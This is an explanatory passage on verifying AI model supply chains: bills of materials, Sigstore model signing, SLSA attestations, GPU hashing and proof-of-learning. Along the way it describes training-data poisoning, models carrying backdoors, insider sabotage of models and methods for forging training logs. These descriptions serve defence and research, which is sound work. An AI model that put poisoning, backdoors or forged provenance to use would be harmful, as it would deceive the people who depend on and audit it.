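The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated the guidance for ordinary software on 29 July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 other bodies, replaces a US document from 2021. It sets out 17 data fields, nine for the list and eight for each component, and six practices, such as issuing a new list with every release and including each component's own components. The guidance applies to AI systems because they are software, but CISA left the AI-specific elements to the G7 document.

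An ordinary software bill of materials isn't enough for a model. CISA lets suppliers leave out files that aren't code, so they could follow its guidance without listing the weights or the letters. CISA's relationship field covers components that a program needs to work, but not an earlier model from which a developer derived a new one.

CISA is stricter than the G7 group about missing information. It says a supplier that leaves a field empty should state whether it doesn't know the answer or is withholding it. The distinction is useful because a firm that has lost track of its training data poses a different risk from one that is keeping the data secret.

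### CycloneDX and SPDX

Most suppliers write these lists in one of two formats, and CISA advises customers to accept either. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to describe a model in CycloneDX. Following OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the firm's entry might begin like this:

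```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "clinic-letter-summariser",
      "version": "1.0",
      "components": [{
        "type": "file",
        "name": "model-00001-of-00004.safetensors",
        "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3fa9…"}]
      }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
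          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "downloaded-model-8b",
          "version": "9d02…"
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{
            "type": "dataset",
            "name": "Cleaned clinic letters",
            "classification": "Confidential",
            "sensitiveData": ["Medical records"]
          }]
        }
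      }
    }
  }
}
```

This example shortens the hashes and omits the other three weight files, the tokeniser and the software. The ancestor's version, which is important and easy to forget, is the hash of the commit that the firm downloaded. OWASP CycloneDX's example of how to declare an ancestor names a Llama model but, like the tags on Hugging Face, omits the version.

The firm could describe the letters inside the model's entry, as above, or give them a separate entry and link to it. OWASP CycloneDX recommends the first method for private data, such as health records. The format also lets a supplier declare that its list of files is complete, so a customer who finds an extra file knows to be suspicious of it.

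SPDX added AI features in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that a working group added one set of fields for models and another for datasets. The model fields cover licences, architecture, training and known risks. SPDX gives the model, the dataset and the earlier model separate entries and links them with named relationships, much as PROV does.

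| What the firm records | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A component of type `machine-learning-model` | An `AIPackage` |
| The letters | An item in the model card, or a component of type `data` | A `DatasetPackage` |
| The use of the letters in training | The letters' place in the model card | A `trainedOn` relationship |
| The derivation from the downloaded model | `ancestors`, under `pedigree` | A `descendantOf` relationship |

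*TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a rival format, criticises both SPDX and CycloneDX for failing to distinguish training data from test data. This seems too harsh on SPDX, which has a separate `testedOn` relationship. It is fairer to CycloneDX, whose model card lists training and evaluation datasets together, so the firm would have to explain each dataset's role in its description.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares the two formats field by field and finds other gaps. It finds no clear place in either to record a model's quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits to save memory). It also finds that only CycloneDX has a counterpart for a list of per-file hashes, but this is debatable because SPDX can list files individually with a checksum for each.

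### What programs can fill in

Writing such a list by hand takes time, so OWASP offers a free generator. It takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, gathers what it can from the model's page and files, and writes a CycloneDX list with a completeness score out of 100. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) applies the generator to 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads.

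| Category | Points available | Average share filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Basic information about the model | 20 | 82% |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |

The average score was 54.3 after penalties for missing important fields. Even this score is inflated, because the required fields include the format's version and a serial number, which the generator can supply without any information about the model. The metadata score was 40% for nearly every model because the generator almost always filled in the same two fields out of five.

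The fields customers would most want to read were often empty. Erfan and colleagues found a licence in 73% of the lists, the name of at least one dataset in 39%, and hyperparameters in 25%. Nearly every list had a description, but few descriptions were meaningful. Much of this is probably due to the gaps in public documentation described earlier, but the generator may have caused some of it. The team's check could not rule this out, because it compared a sample of 100 lists with the generator's own score reports, not with the models' pages. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a list with the wrong dataset would score as well as one with the right dataset.

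A program that runs during training can record more. Erfan and colleagues mention one such program, AIBoMGen, which captures the datasets, software environment and hashes. The invented firm could get most of this information from DVC and MLflow, but it would still need people to judge how sensitive the letters are, what the licences permit and when a clinician shouldn't trust a summary.

### Whether the lists improve security

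The hospital might want to find every product that uses a version of PyTorch from before weight-only loading became the default. If its suppliers have all provided lists, an engineer can search them in minutes. Otherwise she has to write to each supplier and wait. A similar search would help if the publisher of the firm's starting model announced that someone had tampered with the weights. CISA says that organisations with lists respond significantly faster to new flaws, which is plausible, but it gives no figures.

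The search works only if somebody has already found the flaw, published it and identified the component well enough for a program to match it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group therefore warns that a list "by itself is not sufficient" and that organisations need to connect it to scanning tools and security advisories. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, helped draft the G7 document, but its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) claims that a list combined with the right tools "effectively ensures the cybersecurity of an AI system". This is too strong, because even a perfect list wouldn't have stopped Ding from uploading Google's files or kept the source code of Claude Code out of a public package, and it can't prevent distillation. A list mainly helps with faults in components that a customer or supplier already knows by name.

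Lists also go out of date. CISA wants a new one for each release but worries that online services can change so often that this would overwhelm suppliers and customers. Suppliers can reduce the burden by generating lists automatically and letting customers' programs fetch the current one. Automation doesn't solve the problem for AI systems that look up documents or call other programs as they run. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue for AI bills of materials but concede that a list can't capture how such a system behaves at a particular moment.

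Another objection is that a customer can't tell whether the list is true. A supplier can sign a false list, so a signature doesn't prove that the list is accurate. For ordinary software, CISA suggests analysing the finished program for components missing from the list. This doesn't work as well for a model's training data, because people can learn little about the data from the weights. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the customer may have an obvious case for breach of contract if a product turns out to differ from its list. That should discourage false entries, but only to the extent that suppliers expect someone to discover them.

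#### Trade secrets

Many of the largest developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson therefore expect the origin fields to be empty for many of the most widely used models. They would still keep the fields and make suppliers record each gap, partly in the hope that visible gaps will create pressure for openness. A customer could also ask a narrow question instead of asking for the whole list. For example, a European hospital might accept a certificate that all the training data came from places with data-protection laws, without learning which places.

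US regulators made a similar compromise over internet-connected cars. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the Commerce Department first proposed that manufacturers and importers file a list of components every year. It dropped the idea after they objected that the information was sensitive. Manufacturers and importers now certify that they have investigated their supply chains, and keep the supporting documents in case the department asks for them. This protects the sensitive information, but customers have to trust the supplier's certificate and the department's willingness to check.

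#### Who would make suppliers write the lists

A supplier has little reason to write a list if no customer asks for one, and customers can't easily ask for one until people agree on what it should contain. Friedman and Leiserson think governments should work on both problems at once. A standard that experts agreed on but nobody demanded might never be used. If governments required lists before experts had agreed on the contents, each customer might ask for something different, and suppliers would probably oppose the rule.

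Under their plan, contracts would first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of their software, models and datasets and to use it when a new risk appears. Meanwhile, a working group would decide what a list must contain at minimum. Their draft legislation allows 540 days for that and another 180 for changing the procurement rules. They suggest starting with 21 fields, less than half the number in the G7 document. Friedman spent more than a decade in the US government, where he led work on software bills of materials, so he isn't a neutral judge of the idea. But the memo openly discusses the difficulties, including how hard it is to hash a very large dataset or trace data to its country of origin.

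Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7 elements can serve as a minimum, because they aren't mandatory. This objection is weak, since the July guidance for ordinary software is presented as a baseline even though it creates no new requirements either. Their complaint about vagueness is more serious. Under "security controls", one supplier might write "encryption" and another might attach 30 pages, and a program couldn't compare the two.

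According to Morgan Lewis, US law has required a software bill of materials for certain medical devices with cybersecurity risks since March 2023, and the regulator may refuse an application if the list is inadequate. A company could therefore need an ordinary software list to sell its model as part of such a device in the United States, even though the G7 elements remain voluntary.

### The EU's documentation duties

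Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act require the provider of a high-risk AI system to prepare technical documentation that covers much of the same information as a bill of materials, though the Act doesn't require one by name. Article 13 requires the provider to inform the organisations that use the system. The table matches the main subjects of Annex IV, as Friedman and Leiserson summarise them, with the closest G7 elements.

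| Annex IV subject | Closest G7 elements |
|---|---|
| System architecture | System components, system data flow, model properties |
| Software components | System components, infrastructure software |
| Training methods | Model training properties |
| Training datasets and their provenance | The dataset cluster |
| Testing procedures | Security metrics, and links to outside documents |

The G7 elements match the Act's requirements least well on testing. They can record security scores and a link to a report, but the Act also requires a provider to explain how it tested the system. Morgan Lewis likewise expects the G7 list to help with some of the Act's duties and advises companies to look for gaps between the list and the Act.

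These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The August 2028 date is for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The firm would have until August 2028 if its summariser counted as a medical device that needed an outside body's approval. The Act's separate documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act exempts many open-source models from part of these duties, so the firm may still get little information from the publisher of its starting model.

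## How signatures and attestations protect the record

A hospital that receives the invented firm's model and bill of materials still has to check whether anybody changed either of them in transit. A digital signature can reveal such changes, but a model consists of several files, and a signature on the weights alone would not reveal a swapped entry in the tokeniser. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, issued a common format for signing a whole model at once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

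### Signing and checking a model

The signing program begins by computing a hash of every file in the model's folder. It then writes a manifest, which lists each file next to its hash. The firm's manifest might look like this, with illustrative hashes cut short:

```
model-00001-of-00004.safetensors   3fa9…
model-00002-of-00004.safetensors   b71c…
model-00003-of-00004.safetensors   08d4…
model-00004-of-00004.safetensors   e652…
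config.json                        91af…
tokenizer.json                     5c0b…
```

The program signs only the manifest. One signature is enough because changing a file changes its hash, and changing a hash in the manifest invalidates the signature. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the program puts the manifest and the signature in one envelope, then adds whatever the recipient needs to check them, such as a certificate (a signed statement of who owns a public key). The firm publishes all of this beside the model in a small separate file, called a detached signature, so software that doesn't support signing can still load the weights.

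After downloading the model, the hospital runs a command that checks the signature on the manifest, hashes every file again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Red Hat's engineers tried this on one of IBM's Granite models. The check succeeded on the complete copy and failed after they deleted the configuration file.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but it would let someone combine files that don't belong together. The firm's new weights and last year's tokeniser would both have valid signatures, even if they didn't work together. A publisher could instead pack everything into one file and sign that, as publishers of operating systems often do. Red Hat objects that changing one setting would then mean signing and distributing the whole package again. It also claims that checking a package requires loading all of it into memory, but this isn't generally true,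 because a program can hash a file by reading a small piece at a time.

The hospital also has to tell the program whose signature to expect. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the model and sign it with a different key, and the model would still pass the check. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* already includes the email address that IBM signs with. The command also skips two items that belong to Git, so the signature doesn't protect them.

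### Short-lived certificates and a public log

Anyone who signs with a long-lived private key has to keep it safe for years. If a thief copies the key, the owner must warn everyone who trusts it, which is hard on a large scale. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids most of this work by using each key only once.

Suppose an engineer at the firm wants to sign the model. Her computer creates a public and a private key, and she logs in through an identity provider, a company that vouches for her account. The provider issues a token containing her email address. Her computer sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to her address. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Her computer signs the manifest and discards the private key, which Sigstore never receives. An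 automated training job can sign in the same way with a token that identifies the job.

The certificate will have expired by the time the hospital downloads the model, so the hospital needs evidence that the firm signed while the certificate was valid. The engineer's computer sends Rekor, a public transparency log, the signature, the certificate and the hash of the signed data, and Rekor records the time. The hospital's program checks that the certificate was valid at that time.

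The log also makes it harder for an insider to sign a model in secret. Suppose an employee authorised to sign for the firm alters the weights, signs them and sends them to one hospital. With an ordinary key, the rest of the firm might never find out. With Sigstore, the hospital's program would reject a signature that had no log entry, so the employee would have to log it. Anyone can read the log, so the firm could see that somebody had signed a model it never released. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives this kind of insider attack as a reason for the log.

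The log doesn't prevent the signing or show that the model is harmful, so someone has to compare the log's entries with the firm's list of releases. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work by the security company Trail of Bits on a program that alerts people when a new entry uses their identity. The alerts should go to more than one person, in case one of the recipients is the dishonest employee.

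Users of Sigstore have to trust several other organisations. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio accepts a valid token as proof of identity, so anyone who gets into the engineer's account can sign as her. Sigstore's *Threat Model* therefore recommends two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Fulcio could also issue a false certificate. The *Security model* of PyPI, the main site that distributes Python software, compares Fulcio to the authorities that vouch for websites, and notes that a second public log lets people check which certificates it has issued. A company that wants to keep a project secret can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders can't look for suspicious signings.

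### Merkle trees

Public logs use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that ends in a single hash called the root, so that people can check one entry without downloading millions. The same structure works for the firm's four 4 GB weight files. In the diagram, H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining two hashes end to end.

```
                root = H(h12 + h34)
               /                   \
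      h12 = H(h1 + h2)       h34 = H(h3 + h4)
        /        \             /        \
      h1          h2         h3          h4
    file 1      file 2     file 3      file 4
```

If the firm replaces file 3, it has to read 4 GB to compute the new h3. It then recalculates h34 and the root from hashes of 32 bytes each, which takes almost no time. If it had hashed the four files as one stream, it would normally have to read all 16 GB again. At 500 MB a second, the tree reduces the reading time from 32 seconds to eight.

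Suppose the hospital has the signed root and receives only file 3. It computes h3 itself, and the firm sends it the only other hashes it needs, h4 and h12, which total 64 bytes. The hospital combines h3 with h4 to get h34, then combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If that root matches the signed one, file 3 belongs to the model.

With so few files, the tree has little advantage over the manifest, which also lets the firm rehash only the file that changed. The tree is more useful for a large dataset, because the proof that an item is included grows by only one hash each time the number of items doubles. A list of hashes for all 40,000 letters would take up 1.28 MB, but a proof for one letter needs 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. The firm could use that proof to show a clinic that a letter was in the signed dataset without handing over the other 39,999. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues were still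 deciding whether to encode every record in Google's datasets or just note each dataset's address.

### Hashing on graphics processors

A check on the day of the download doesn't protect the hospital if an intruder alters the files a week later. The hospital would have to repeat the check every time it loads the model, and that can be slow. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their software, Sentry, does the hashing on the GPU, where the weights have to go anyway.

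Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and has thousands of GPU threads (small parallel tasks) hash one block each. It then combines the hashes in pairs, as in a Merkle tree, until one is left. A model's layers are usually scattered around the GPU's memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of reading them. Copying all the layers into one continuous area was fairly fast but doubled the memory needed. Hashing each layer separately was usually slowest, but it shows which layers changed, which is useful when fine-tuning alters only some of them. The best all-round method left the layers in place and used a table of their addresses, which needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

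A Merkle tree doesn't suit training data, because training programs shuffle the examples and the root depends on their order. Sentry uses lattice hashing for datasets instead. It turns each example into a row of 32 numbers between 0 and 65,535, then adds the rows column by column:

total = Σ h(Mᵢ) mod 2¹⁶

Here h(Mᵢ) is the row for example i, and "mod 2¹⁶" means keeping the remainder after dividing by 65,536. The order of addition doesn't affect the total. If a patient withdrew a letter, the firm could subtract that letter's row instead of hashing the other letters again. Sentry can also keep a separate total for each source, so the firm could compare each clinic's letters with a total that the clinic had signed.

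This convenience has two drawbacks. Sentry can compute the final total only after reading the whole dataset, so the model may already have trained on altered letters for one full pass. Addition also gives an attacker more freedom, because a group of altered letters only has to produce the right total. How hard that is depends partly on the length of the hash.

Gan and Ghodsi tested two datasets, one of 50,000 small images and one of 40,000 short texts, and models with 60 million to 1.6 billion weights. They compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with a 64-core AMD processor running Sigstore's usual method.

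| Test | Result with Sentry |
|---|---|
| Merkle tree, layers left in place | 11 to 269 times as fast |
| Lattice hashing of models | 5 to 500 times as fast |
| Loading, preparing and checking the images | Up to 27 times as fast |
| Loading, preparing and checking the texts | Up to 10 times as fast |
| Checking as a share of that time, small batches of images | 13%, down from 41% |
| Checking as a share of that time, small batches of texts | 5%, down from 76% |

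The figure of 269 is for SHA3, a hash function that ordinary processors compute slowly. With the more common SHA-256, for which many processors have special instructions, the speedup on this GPU was at most about 30. The comparison also overstates Sentry's advantage because Sigstore's method reads a file from start to finish, which leaves most of the processor's 64 cores idle. A Merkle tree would run faster on that processor too. Sentry works only on NVIDIA's GPUs, and the largest model in the tests had a fifth as many weights as the firm's. The results still suggest that checking a model each time it is loaded need not cause much delay.

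### Attestations about how a model was made

A signed manifest doesn't tell the hospital how the firm trained the model. For that, the firm can issue an attestation. The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps in making software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies a file by its hash, and a predicate, which makes a claim about it. For model A in the earlier example, an illustrative statement might contain:

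```
Subject      model A, hash 3fa9…
Predicate    type: how the model was made
             made by: the firm's training service
             code: commit 7c1e…
             settings: configuration A, hash d20f…
             inputs: letters 1, hash 66b8…
                     downloaded weights, hash 14ce…
```

The hospital needs to know who filled in these details. If the engineer typed them herself, she could have made a mistake or lied. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of standards that Google made public in 2021, addresses this by grading the system that builds the artefact. According to SLSA (2026), Build Level 2 requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the provenance record. Build Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds apart, so that one build can't plant files in another or reach the key that signs the record.

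Level 2 stops outsiders from passing off an imitation as TanStack's or anyone else's package, because they can't get a record that names the real source. But a developer who can influence the build can still corrupt it. Level 3 reduces the need to trust each developer, although customers then have to trust whoever runs the service.

Training a model is harder to grade than building a program. Chaudhuri and colleagues say the higher levels are particularly difficult to reach because training takes a long time, needs a lot of computing power and is hard to isolate. Google was starting with a simpler record, which linked each model to the account that had trained it. The most reliable method they describe for recording inputs is to run each job in a sandbox (a closed environment) that blocks any file not on a declared list. This works only if the organisation makes every team use it. A program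 can also collect the information from general file-access logs, but matching low-level entries to particular datasets may be difficult.

### Blocking a model that lacks evidence

Attestations are useful only if somebody checks them before running the model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automatic gate that does this before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys anything with an outside file. The gate looks for six claims about training:

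| Training claim | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Data lineage | Names, versions or hashes of the datasets, and how the developer sampled them |
| Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration and commits |
| Dependencies and environment | Exact package versions, the container image's digest and the versions of critical libraries |
| Hyperparameters | A hash of the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds |
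| Computing hardware | A hash of the type of processor and the versions of its driver and tools |
| The run | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs and the hashes of the output files |

Hashing the hyperparameters lets a developer prove later which settings it used without revealing them now. However, a rival could discover the settings by hashing likely combinations until one matched. An unpredictable random seed would make that much harder, but many engineers use a predictable one, such as 42.

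The developer writes these claims as in-toto statements and signs them through Sigstore. Each statement contains the model's hash, so an attacker can't attach the claims to an altered model. A file name or a label such as "latest" wouldn't offer this protection.

The developer records six more claims about the release in a CycloneDX bill of materials. These claims identify the model and its file format, declare any code inside it, summarise scans and tests, and list the permissions the model needs, such as internet access.

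The gate checks the format, the signatures and the claims, scans the files for dangerous code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads a checkpoint with no named signer, in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and records what is missing, so a person can ask the publisher for a signature or convert the files to a safer format. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can load the checkpoint there, and the gate blocks the checkpoint if it tries to contact an outside server.

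Quarantine is a sensible response to missing evidence, because most public models would fail a rule that required all 12 claims. But a busy team might get used to releasing models from quarantine without reading the record.

Tan and colleagues have no measured results yet. In their four-page position paper, they plan to test the gate on a fake software package, malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors (hidden behaviour that a rare input triggers). They will measure the share of attack steps at which at least one rule raises an alarm. They will also count false alarms on harmless models, which will matter at least as much because a gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on the first measure. They acknowledge that scanning can't reliably find a subtle backdoor.

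### From photographs to models

Another approach comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets a standard for signed records of how someone made or edited a photograph or video. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same records to models and datasets. Each record lists a file's "ingredients", which for a fine-tuned model are the model it started from and the fine-tuning dataset. For a checkpoint, they are the previous checkpoint and the training data. If the firm's publisher recorded its checkpoints this way, users could tell which later releases shared an ancestor.

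The guidance recommends separate records for the training and test data, because an attacker could do harm just by moving examples from one to the other. A developer can also use the record to forbid others from training on a model's outputs, but a rival can ignore this signed request, so it doesn't prevent distillation.

Much of this approach comes from VAMP, a system that Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft Research proposed in 2021 in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They adapted it from an earlier system for news images. The creator of a dataset, program or model signs a manifest containing the artefact's hash and submits it to a ledger that nobody can alter undetected. Before training, the developer checks the data and software against their manifests, then signs a new manifest for the finished model.

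### Why a valid signature doesn't make a model safe

Stokes and colleagues write that if hashes authenticate the datasets, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". They also present this as a way to prevent data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. It prevents poisoning after the creator signs the data. But if the data was poisoned before signing, the signature will still be valid, and later checks will confirm only that the data, including the harmful examples, hasn't changed.

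The hospital can infer that a validly signed model is safe to use only if it assumes that nobody had taken over the signer's account or computer, that the signer knew what the files contained, and that any claims about them were honest. Even then, a model made exactly as described might summarise this hospital's letters badly.

#### A compromised signer

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files in the name of TanStack, which makes tools for web developers. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured workflow automatically ran it with the project's permissions. The attackers' code hid malicious files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When that workflow next ran, the files copied its identity token from memory and used it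 to sign and publish the packages.

The attestations were valid and accurate. They named the right repository, workflow and build service, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The service was only at Build Level 2, although some reports said that the packages had met Level 3. SLSA's maintainers argue that a Level 3 service would have stopped the attackers from poisoning the cache. This is convincing, though they have an interest in saying so, and they concede that the standard doesn't cover the faulty workflow that let the attackers in. The workflow runs that published the packages had ended in failure, and the maintainers estimate that a simpler measure, an alert for failed runs that publish packages, would have exposed the attack within minutes.

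Customers can protect themselves against a corrupted build service by having someone they trust rebuild the program elsewhere and compare the results. This is much harder for a model, because models are difficult to rebuild exactly.

#### A mistaken or dishonest signer

The firm's first cleaning script turned "2.5 mg" into "25 mg", which was an honest mistake. The firm could sign the damaged letters, the script and the resulting model, and all three signatures would be valid. A signature would also be valid if a clinician wrote misleading summaries on purpose and the firm signed them without noticing.

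An insider can also sabotage a model before anyone signs it. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's models, and they attribute such attacks to a lack of authenticity checks. A signature check could have caught the intern changing a signed file. But if the intern had changed a training script before the model was signed, the company might have signed the sabotaged model.

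A dishonest firm could claim that it trained model A on letters 2 when it used letters 1. The hash of letters 2 and the signature would both be correct. To catch the lie, the hospital would need evidence that the training took place as claimed, which is harder to produce than a correct hash or signature.

Signatures are still valuable when something goes wrong, because the firm can't easily deny having released a model that it signed.

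#### What each kind of signature proves

| What the hospital checks | What a valid result proves | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest signed with a bare key | Someone with the key signed this list, and the files match it | Who holds the key, and when they signed |
| Manifest signed with an ordinary certificate | As above, and a certificate authority linked the key to a name | Whether someone has since stolen the key |
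| Manifest signed through Sigstore | Someone able to act as this account or job signed the list while the certificate was valid, and the public log has an entry for it | Whether the rightful owner was in control |
| Signed dataset | The data hasn't changed since the signing | Whether it was accurate or harmless to begin with |
| SLSA provenance, Build Level 2 | A hosted service recorded that it built this file from the named source | Whether someone interfered with the build |
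| SLSA provenance, Build Level 3 | As above, and the service isolated the build and protected its signing key | Whether the source itself was safe |
| Signed training claims or bill of materials | The signer made these claims about this exact file | Whether the claims are true or complete |

These results depend on the hash function, the signing software and the services that issue certificates all working as intended. Few customers have time to check every signature and attestation themselves, so SLSA allows a trusted organisation to check the attestations and sign a summary. This saves customers most of the work, but they must also trust that organisation.

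### Which model hubs use signatures

Adoption of signing is uneven. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge, and customers can check the signatures with OpenSSF's free program. NVIDIA calls itself the first major hub to offer signing for the models it hosts, but Hugging Face has an older signing option that is little used.

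The badge on NVIDIA's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match Meta's originals. NVIDIA also instructs customers to download the model, signature and certificate from its own servers. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace all three, so a cautious customer would keep an earlier copy of the certificate or confirm it some other way.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has tested a method that requires less effort from developers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated its format, but the same article calls the work an experiment. The method makes the hub responsible for vouching for its users. An intruder who took over the hub might be able to sign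 as any of them, though the false signatures would appear in the public log.

A model signed only at upload is unprotected between training and upload. Google (2025) recommends signing during training, then checking the signature when a developer uploads the model, when someone chooses it for deployment, and before any other use. Sigstore's developers want training frameworks to sign a model whenever an engineer saves it, so nobody has to remember to do it.

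Most hubs have relied on other protections. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face was the only hub in its comparison with active, documented security measures. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and exposed access keys, and labels a file "Safe" if it finds no problem. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub relied on safer file formats, while PyTorch Hub had no protections of its own. Scanning can detect a malicious program but not a change to a few thousand weights.

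Developers can sign their models without waiting for the hubs, because a detached signature is just another file in the model's folder. IBM signs its Granite models this way through Sigstore, although it still describes the feature as experimental. The invented firm could do the same and state the email address it signs with in its contract with the hospital, where an attacker who controlled the download page couldn't change it.

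## Checking a model's origin without trusting its record

A signature doesn't stop the invented firm from lying about which letters it used, and many models on public sites have no training record. A developer may also have a reason to hide a model's origin, such as a licence that forbids commercial use of the original model.

Someone who doubts a model's record may want to know whether the developer trained the model as claimed, or whether it derives from a particular earlier model. Checking how a model was trained usually requires the developer's cooperation, because only the developer has the data. But comparing two models' weights, or even just their answers, may be enough to show whether one derives from the other.

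### Re-running part of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers keep a log of each training run, with regular checkpoints, the settings, and the examples used between checkpoints. A verifier picks a segment of the run, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the training steps and checks whether they lead to the checkpoint at its end. An honest developer can record this log during training with little extra work, while someone who stole only the final weights would lack the earlier checkpoints and training data needed to pass the check.

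The re-run rarely reproduces the recorded checkpoint exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the verifier must allow a margin of error. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) measures the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If they moved a distance of 10 and the re-run ended 0.1 away from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 1%.

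Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks a sample. Suppose a log has 100 segments and a forger invented ten of them. A verifier who re-runs ten segments at random has a 33% chance of missing every fake. If only one segment is fake, she has a 90% chance of missing it. She can improve her odds by choosing the segments where the weights changed most, since a forger may need a large change somewhere to reach the stolen weights.

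Forgers soon had better methods than a large jump. The original proposal assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described an attack that does this. The attacker makes small changes to the examples until a training step moves the weights to the next invented checkpoint. A verifier who repeats the step with the altered examples gets a match. One suggested countermeasure was to reduce the margin later in training.

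A year later, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented further logs that passed verification despite containing updates that honest training could not have produced. It also pointed out that a log shows who trained a model first only if nobody can construct another valid history with less computation than training requires.

The 2023 work on verifying training data combined checks that need little compute, run on every segment of training, with compute-intensive re-runs of a few segments. The verifier looks for odd jumps in the loss and in the distance the weights moved. She can also test whether the model fits the listed examples unusually well just after the segment, because models tend to overfit briefly to the data they were just trained on. She then re-runs the segments that look suspicious.

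Donaghy and colleagues made training exactly repeatable, but considerably slower. Exact repeatability would remove the margin that forgers exploit, because a re-run would either produce the published hash or fail the check. But the verifier would still need the training data, and the firm can't give her the clinic letters.

### Proving a computation without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The firm would first publish a commitment to the letters, such as the root of a Merkle tree, which would bind it to those exact letters without revealing anything useful about them. Software would then turn the training computation into a long list of equations linking the letters, the intermediate results and the final weights. The firm's computer would solve the equations and produce a proof for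 the hospital to check.

The hospital can check millions of equations quickly because of a property of polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1). Many proof systems encode the computation so that the equations all hold only if two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the hospital's program tests one random point out of 2²⁵⁵, a false claim has less than a one in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing. The firm's software also adds random terms so that the tested value reveals nothing about the letters.

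In principle, these proofs of computation would solve the forgery problem, because forging a history would take nearly as much work as producing an honest one. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* recommended them for this reason. But generating a proof takes far more work than the original computation. The proofs are also hard to apply to training, because proof systems use exact whole numbers, while training uses rounded decimals and functions such as exponentials. Researchers first proved that small, already trained models had computed their outputs correctly. Systems such as zkDL (2023) and Kaizen (2024) then extended the method to training.

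### A proof for fine-tuning

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a system for language models. Before training, the developer publishes three values:

- a hash of the starting weights
- a commitment to the dataset, which covers each example, its answer, its source and its licence
- a hash of the training plan, including the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the rules for choosing examples

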